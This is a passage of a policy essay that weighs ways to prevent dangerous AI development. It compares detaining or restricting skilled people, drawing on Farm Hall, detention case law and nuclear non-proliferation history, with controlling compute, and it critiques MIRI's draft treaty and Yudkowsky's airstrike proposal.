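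Unlike making bombs from ordinary materials, training the largest AI systems takes huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city. A government can monitor those without putting a camera on anyone. But as the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls, more people will be able to train dangerous systems on equipment that is hard to notice. The choice would then be closer to the one Bostrom describes. This is a good reason to act while the equipment is still large, but a weak reason to start watching everyone now.

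### Farm Hall

In the spring of 1945, Allied teams in Germany captured ten nuclear scientists, including Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission. From July they held the men at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. R. V. Jones, the British intelligence official who suggested the house, later recalled hearing that an American general wanted to deal with German nuclear physics by shooting the physicists. If his account is right, officials chose to detain the scientists rather than kill them.

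The Allies detained the German scientists to keep them from working for the Soviet Union or France and to learn how close Germany had come to a bomb, which they found out by listening through hidden microphones. The detention had almost no legal basis. The British brought no charges, no court reviewed the case, and for months the prisoners could not tell their families where they were. One of them, Max von Laue, had opposed the Nazis and taken no part in the nuclear project.

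The British sent all ten home in January 1946. The Soviet Union had meanwhile recruited other German scientists, and it tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of information from Klaus Fuchs, so holding these ten did not delay it much. In April 1946, the Allies restricted conduct instead of people by banning applied nuclear research in occupied Germany. In 1957, six of the ten signed a declaration in which 18 leading West German scientists refused to take any part in making nuclear weapons. If the general had got his way, nobody would have learned that these six would refuse.

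Detaining the men at Farm Hall for half a year at the end of a world war is easier to defend than doing the same in peacetime. The Fourth Geneva Convention, adopted in 1949, lets a country at war intern enemy civilians if its security makes this absolutely necessary. A court or board must then reconsider each case at least twice a year. The men had no such review, though the British released them at about the time the first one would have been due.

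### Punishing acts and confining people for what they can do

Confining someone for an ability needs a different justification from punishing them for a crime, though the two might feel much the same to a prisoner. An engineer can avoid punishment by obeying the law, but she cannot unlearn what she knows, so a state that confines her for her ability has no obvious date to release her.

Criminal law punishes attempts and conspiracies, so it can apply before a catastrophe happens. A legislature could also make it a crime to gather chips for a forbidden training run. But all of these laws require an act. Stephen Morse, an American law professor and psychologist, argued in *Neither Desert nor Disease* (1999) that the state may ordinarily confine dangerous people only if they deserve it because of a crime or if a disease has left them unable to control themselves rationally. Neither ground covers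 a dangerous person who is sane and has committed no crime, and a free society mostly accepts the risk.

*Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) shows how far American courts will let a state go in confining someone to prevent future crimes. Leroy Hendricks had sexually abused children for decades and was about to finish a prison sentence. He admitted that he could not control the urge under stress, and said that only his death would guarantee that he stopped. Kansas confined him indefinitely as a "sexually violent predator", and the Supreme Court upheld this by five votes to four. The majority said that dangerousness alone is ordinarily not enough. The state also had to prove that he had a mental abnormality or personality disorder that made him likely to reoffend. The Kansas law required an earlier charge or conviction, proof beyond reasonable doubt and a yearly review.

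Morse objects that Kansas treated Hendricks as responsible when it punished him and as not responsible when it wanted to keep him confined. The criticism seems right, but even the loose standard that let Kansas confine him would not cover an AI engineer who has no record of harming anyone, has no disorder, and is able to stop.

After the attacks of September 2001, the British Parliament let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if the government could not deport them. In *A and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), often called the Belmarsh case, the House of Lords held by eight votes to one that this violated the suspects' human rights. Most of the judges accepted that there was an emergency that threatened the whole country. But the law did not apply to British suspects who posed the same danger, and it let the foreigners go free if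 they found another country to take them. If the government could manage the danger from British suspects without locking them up, it had not shown that it needed to lock up the foreigners.

Parliament replaced detention with "control orders", which could impose curfews and restrict travel and communication for citizens and foreigners alike. A state that detained Chinese AI researchers but not Americans doing identical work would have difficulty passing the same test.

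The philosopher Alec Walen's theory of detention explains most of these cases. In *A Unified Theory of Detention* (2011), he argues that the state must presume that people who can govern their own conduct will obey the law, so it may not detain them for long merely because they might break it. People can lose this protection by committing serious crimes. It also doesn't cover people the state can't adequately police, such as enemy soldiers, whom no criminal law deters from fighting. An engineer at a company in San Francisco is easy to police, because officials know where she works and can inspect her computers. The exception for people who can't be policed might cover someone who has already trained an illegal system and would escape to a country that protects such projects.

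Defenders of detention can point out that courts developed these rules for crimes that kill a few people, or at most a few thousand. If one engineer could end humanity, the presumption in her favour might seem far too generous. Quarantine also confines innocent people, but someone with a deadly infection can harm others without choosing to, and a quarantine usually ends within weeks. Confinement for knowledge would have to last until the knowledge was useless or somebody found a way to make AI safe, and it would have to cover tens of thousands of people to have much effect. A short detention during a real emergency, with a judge, a deadline and compensation, is conceivable, but nobody has proposed a version that would work for longer.

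### What could be defended for AI

The best controls for AI would mostly restrict equipment and particular acts. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department began in November 2026 to require licences for exporting advanced chips to data centres in any country if they would give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The aim was to keep China from renting access to chips it cannot buy, not to prevent extinction, but the rule shows that a government can regulate computing power across borders without deciding which engineers are dangerous.

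| Measure | Could a state defend it for AI? | Safeguards it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for very large training runs | Yes | Published threshold, reasons for a refusal, appeal to a court |
| Vetting of staff who can copy or unlock powerful models | Yes | Focus on conduct and access, same standard for all nationalities, a chance to answer |
| Secrecy for specific dangerous details | Sometimes | Narrow definition, expiry date, protection for people who report dangers |
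| Ban on leaving the country | Only for people who face trial or have broken the law | Judge's order and a time limit |
| Constant surveillance of everyone | No, while large data centres are easier to watch | None that seems adequate |
| Long detention for ability alone | No | None that seems adequate |

The United States had not published its framework for AI models by October 2026, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. RAND, which studied security rules in seven American industries, warns that overly strict rules could create barriers for small firms and limit innovation. Requiring licences only for very large training runs would help, since start-ups and universities could not afford runs that large.

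People who lose work for everyone else's safety should also be compensated. If a law closed a whole branch of AI research, the engineers working in it would have done nothing wrong, and a government could pay to retrain them or offer them other jobs, as governments have done for weapons scientists. An engineer with well-paid, legal work has less reason to take her skills to a country that ignores the ban.

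## Comparison with nuclear non-proliferation

Governments have tried since the 1940s to limit who has nuclear weapons. They have done this mostly by controlling uranium and plutonium, rather than by trying to control everyone who understands nuclear physics.

### How the regime works

The main agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It is a bargain between the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and everybody else. The five promise not to pass on nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections, and in return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

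India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. All four now have nuclear weapons. There are nine nuclear powers, fewer than many people once expected, but nobody can say how much of that is due to the treaty, because many countries relied on an ally's weapons or decided that the drawbacks of a bomb outweighed the benefits.

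The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the bargain largely by bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The answer should be zero, apart from measurement error. The agency calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity" because that much could be enough for a bomb. At a plant handling 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Bookkeeping alone is too imprecise for a plant that size, so the agency also seals containers and watches them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

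Accounts can also be accurate but incomplete. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA therefore introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material and activities. Inspectors also interview staff, which is one reason Tobey thinks killing scientists harms inspections.

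Export controls cover the equipment. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which goods need an export licence and under what conditions to grant one.

The treaty binds only countries that join it, and it barely addresses private groups. In 2004 the UN Security Council filled part of this gap with Resolution 1540. It requires every country to pass laws banning private persons and groups from making, possessing or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to guard and account for related materials. The resolution is binding, but it sets no penalty for countries that fail to pass these laws, and many have been slow to do so.

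The non-proliferation regime restricts some people. Secrecy laws cover those who work on weapons, and in 2006 the Security Council called on countries to prevent Iranians from getting specialised training that would help Iran's nuclear programme. But no part of the regime requires physicists to register merely for knowing how a bomb works.

### The Nth Country Experiment

An American experiment suggests that trying to control everyone with the relevant knowledge would have been hopeless. Intelligence analysts in the 1950s wondered which country would be the fourth to build a bomb. After France did so in 1960, they began to worry about an unknown "Nth country". President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

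In the spring of 1964 the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates and no experience of weapons work, to design a nuclear weapon. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving documents, the physicists could read only unclassified publications, though they could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They had to communicate with their supervising committee in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret through a facial expression.

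Dobson and Selden finished their design in under three years. In April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test", and the two then briefed officials at the CIA and elsewhere, in the style of a television news programme. They learned only after their last briefing that the design would probably have worked. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes the result as an official finding that there were essentially no secrets left in designing such weapons.

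Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory chose its recruits carefully, and these three were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. But American universities were producing perhaps a few hundred physicists of that standard each year, and other countries were training more. A government that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by removing capable people would have had to remove new graduates every year.

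The experiment produced a paper design that no one built. The laboratory estimated that an Nth country would need plants costing about $60 million and several hundred people to run them, and that the largest expense would be making the fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes). According to the National Security Archive, access to this material is still the most significant barrier. This is a good reason for inspectors to track the amount of fissile material rather than the number of physicists.

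### Tacit knowledge and the Khan network

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi gave the best argument that people matter more than this suggests. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which draws on interviews with American designers, they argue that building a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. The Soviet Union had detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but both still needed years to make their own.

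A later American mistake supports this view. In the 2000s, the US government wanted to refurbish some old warheads and found that it no longer knew how to make one of the materials in them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the skill cost about $69 million and delayed the work by a year. Frank also told officials in his briefings that passing on real understanding was much harder than handing over a blueprint.

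Tacit knowledge in a large weapons programme is spread among many people, and those who survive an attack can teach others. This weakens the argument that killing experts would destroy the skills that exist only in their heads. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for a generation, much of the skill would disappear and the weapons would be partly "uninvented". People could invent them again, but it would take time. By the same argument, a ban that stopped the largest AI projects for a few decades would erode the tacit knowledge needed to run them, without killing anyone.

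The career of Abdul Qadeer Khan shows how much harm one skilled person can do. In the early 1970s Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that helped develop uranium centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and knowledge of the suppliers, and became a leading figure in its nuclear programme. He later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of businessmen in several countries.

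The network began to collapse in October 2003, when officials intercepted a ship taking centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. The Security Council passed Resolution 1540 less than three months later.

Killing Khan in 1975 might have helped to prevent this, but Pakistan had already begun working on enrichment before he came home, and hardly anyone then knew that he would become a smuggler. Dutch officials could instead have arrested him for copying secrets, a milder step that would have punished something he had already done. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the officials had been ready to arrest Khan in the 1970s but that the CIA had asked them to let him go so that it could watch him.

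Libya's experience supports both sides of the argument about knowledge. When it gave up its programme in December 2003, it had money, drawings and many of the parts, but many of those parts were still in their boxes and it was nowhere near a bomb. Libya apparently lacked people who could make the centrifuges work, but it would not have needed centrifuges if it could have bought the fissile material.

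### Paying scientists to do other work

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, tens of thousands of its weapons scientists were suddenly poor. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea, so they offered the scientists grants.

The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994. It paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, often part-time and at the institutes where they already worked. Over about two decades it supported roughly 2,700 projects and more than 70,000 people for somewhat under $1 billion, or less than $15,000 a person. A similar centre opened in Ukraine.

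The evaluations are mixed. In 2001 the GAO found that the two centres' American-funded projects had employed about 9,700 senior weapons scientists, out of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000, and that officials could not check what the scientists did with the rest of their time. A 2007 GAO review of a related US Department of Energy programme found that more than half of the scientists on the projects it examined had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Some of the money helped Russian institutes recruit young scientists, which was not the programme's aim.

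The best evidence that the grants worked comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber's survey of 602 Russian scientists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were less likely to say so, even after Ball and Gerber controlled for other differences. Some respondents may not have answered truthfully, and those who won grants may have been less tempted to begin with. Still, very few Soviet weapons scientists are known to have gone to work for such governments, and the programme did no harm to those who would never have gone. Russia withdrew in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

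The same approach would cost much more for AI, because AI researchers are so well paid. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Paying each of them $500,000 a year to do something else would cost $2.5 billion a year. That is less than the price of the 100,000 chips that one very large data centre might hold, which would cost about $3.1 billion at the prices they give.

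### Where AI chips resemble uranium

Compute is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gives four reasons to regulate it: large data centres are easy to detect, governments can deny people access to chips, inspectors can count the chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Scher and colleagues add that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Satellites can detect the power lines that supply the largest data centres.

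The analogy fails in several ways. Few civilians need weapons-grade uranium, but the chips that train a dangerous AI system can also run a chatbot or help to design a drug. Inspectors would therefore need to know what each large group of chips was doing, as well as where it was. Limiting the speed of connections between chips may be one technical way around this, because training currently requires much faster connections than running a finished system does. Slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished systems to run.

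A more serious problem is that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb falls slowly if at all. A treaty that controlled only chips would therefore get weaker every year.

AI models can also be copied. If someone steals plutonium, the inspectors' accounts show a shortage, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. Companies have already published many powerful models for anyone to download, and no treaty could recall them. Many chips would also be hard to recover. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million Nvidia H100 chips into China.

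Finally, the nuclear treaty has survived even though four countries outside it have nuclear weapons, none of which has used them. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, a ban would have to prevent every attempt to build one. It would also require more of powerful countries. The nuclear treaty let the five leading powers keep their weapons, whereas an AI ban would require the United States and China to give up a race that each hopes to win.

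### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft is the most detailed attempt to adapt the nuclear non-proliferation regime to superintelligence. They say the political will for it does not exist and that their numbers are best guesses.

The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses.

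| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Only approved methods, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from specific exceptions such as medical technology |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the maximum of 10^24. A lower limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models.

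Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with fewer chips could not easily break the main limit in secret. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, but would have to switch off any chips if inspectors could not tell what they were doing. Countries would have 120 days to gather all the larger groups, although, according to an appendix, finding the smallest could take two years.

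Because better methods would undermine these limits, the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored buildings, and better AI chips. Governments would have to ban the most dangerous of this research, and also ban teaching or publishing it. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal. The drafters rightly admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A ban on teaching raises the same problems as the secrecy laws for nuclear weapons.

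The draft treats researchers as people who can break a law or help to enforce it. Officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would get protection from retaliation and a right to asylum. The draft also cites the Moscow science centre as a model for finding other work for people who lost their jobs.

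The draft treaty does not authorise anyone to kill or detain a person for having a skill, but its clause on punishment is too loose. Penalties must be "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and strong enough to deter. Proportionality sets no obvious maximum penalty for risking everyone's death, and the United States and China both have the death penalty. The drafters also suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court, which tries such crimes, can impose at most life imprisonment, and the treaty could adopt the same limit.

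Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could take "Protective Actions" against any country or group that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it was a member. These could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on equipment. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was attacking and the conditions under which it would stop. The draft lists hardware, facilities and "assets" as targets, and a government might claim that a leading engineer is an asset. Adding a sentence that says people are never targets would close this loophole.

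### The airstrike article

The idea of using force to uphold a ban became famous through *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in *TIME* magazine that March. An open letter the same month had asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky replied that this was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. The ban would include a limit on computation that fell as training methods improved, and governments would track every specialised chip sold.

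Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside an international agreement banning large AI training runs was building a large cluster of chips, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that countries with nuclear weapons should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

He did not call for attacks on legal data centres, or suggest that private citizens should attack anything or that anyone should kill researchers. He also did not propose using nuclear weapons. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he complains that opponents invented quotations in which he proposed this, and says a conventional missile would be enough. But some readers who quoted him accurately were also alarmed, because the article accepts a risk of nuclear war and the strike it describes could kill people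 who work in the building.

Yudkowsky's defence is that a clear threat is less likely to lead to war than a vague one. He cites a view that Hitler misread Britain's polite warnings about Poland in 1939, and says that a similar misunderstanding led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990. If North Korea built a secret data centre with stolen chips, he would have the great powers tell it plainly that they were terrified and would destroy the building. He doubts that North Korea would answer with nuclear weapons, since it would not survive the response. Clear warnings probably prevent some wars, but not those in which each side understands the other and neither will give way.

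### Objections to enforcement by force

The most obvious objection is the risk of war. A commenter under a forum post about *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that the policy might make sense to someone who is 99% sure of doom, but is "absolutely insane" if the chance is below 20%. However, the case for a strike depends on how much it would lower the chance of doom, more than on the chance itself. Suppose a strike has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people. That is 10 million expected deaths, the same as raising the chance of extinction by 0.125 percentage points in a world of 8 billion people. The strike would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than that to save lives on balance. Destroying the only rogue project in the world might do so, but destroying one of twenty probably would not.

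Another commenter there pointed out that Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Someone replied that neither country had nuclear weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the 1981 bombing pushed Iraq from a hesitant effort into a determined, secret nuclear weapons programme.

The intelligence could also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction. Less than two weeks earlier, IAEA inspectors had reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and they were right. An AI treaty would therefore need inspectors who could enter a suspected site before anyone attacked it. The MIRI draft would require access within 24 hours.

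Alioto's objection about countries that never signed, which he illustrated on Shapira's programme with a data centre under the Kremlin, is also a legal one. The MIRI draft justifies attacks on such countries as self-defence, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of countries outside it, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. A strike on a country outside the treaty would still have to meet the Charter's conditions for self-defence or have the Security Council's authorisation. The council could authorise a strike if the United States and China agreed and no other permanent member vetoed it. If those two did agree, most countries would probably give in to sanctions long before a strike took place.

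The draft would also concentrate power in the United States and China, the only initial members of its Executive Council. The council acts by consensus and can amend the treaty without a vote of the other members. A surprise inspection needs the council's approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Either could also block a finding that it had misused force. The other could still monitor it with spies and satellites, but a smaller country would have little protection from the two of them.

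Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse for liberty, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants the race to continue, but it is less convincing as a defence of this particular council, since a treaty could easily give other countries a vote and let an independent court hear complaints.

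### Rules now in force

As of October 2026, no treaty in force forbids building superintelligence or limits the computation used to train AI. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which is ten times MIRI's maximum. Developers may legally exceed this threshold, but they must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. American export controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, mainly to keep the chips from rival countries.

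An effective global ban is therefore a long way off. Yudkowsky told the *New York Times* that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. But the draft by his colleagues at MIRI includes a possible gradual path, starting with shared information and emergency contacts between the US and China. Nuclear arms control also developed in stages. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions because they were hard to detect, and the non-proliferation treaty followed five years later.

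The table compares controlling compute with the two ways of controlling people.

| | Killing people | Restricting people | Controlling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One person at a time, and others can take over the work | People a government can identify and police | Nearly all large projects, if the main chipmaking countries join; less as methods improve |
| Reversibility | None | Partial, since people can return to work but not recover lost years | High for chips that are switched off; none for people who die in a strike |
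| Error | Harmless people die, and the mistake may never come to light | Harmless people lose work or freedom, and courts can correct some mistakes | Useful computing stops; bad intelligence could start a war |
| Abuse | Killers can choose rivals and critics | Officials can silence critics or trap people in a country | A few governments could decide who gets to use AI |
| Legality | Murder in peacetime; disputed for a few weapons scientists in war | Often lawful if narrow and open to review; rarely for long detention based on ability | Lawful through legislation or a treaty; force against countries that never joined is disputed |
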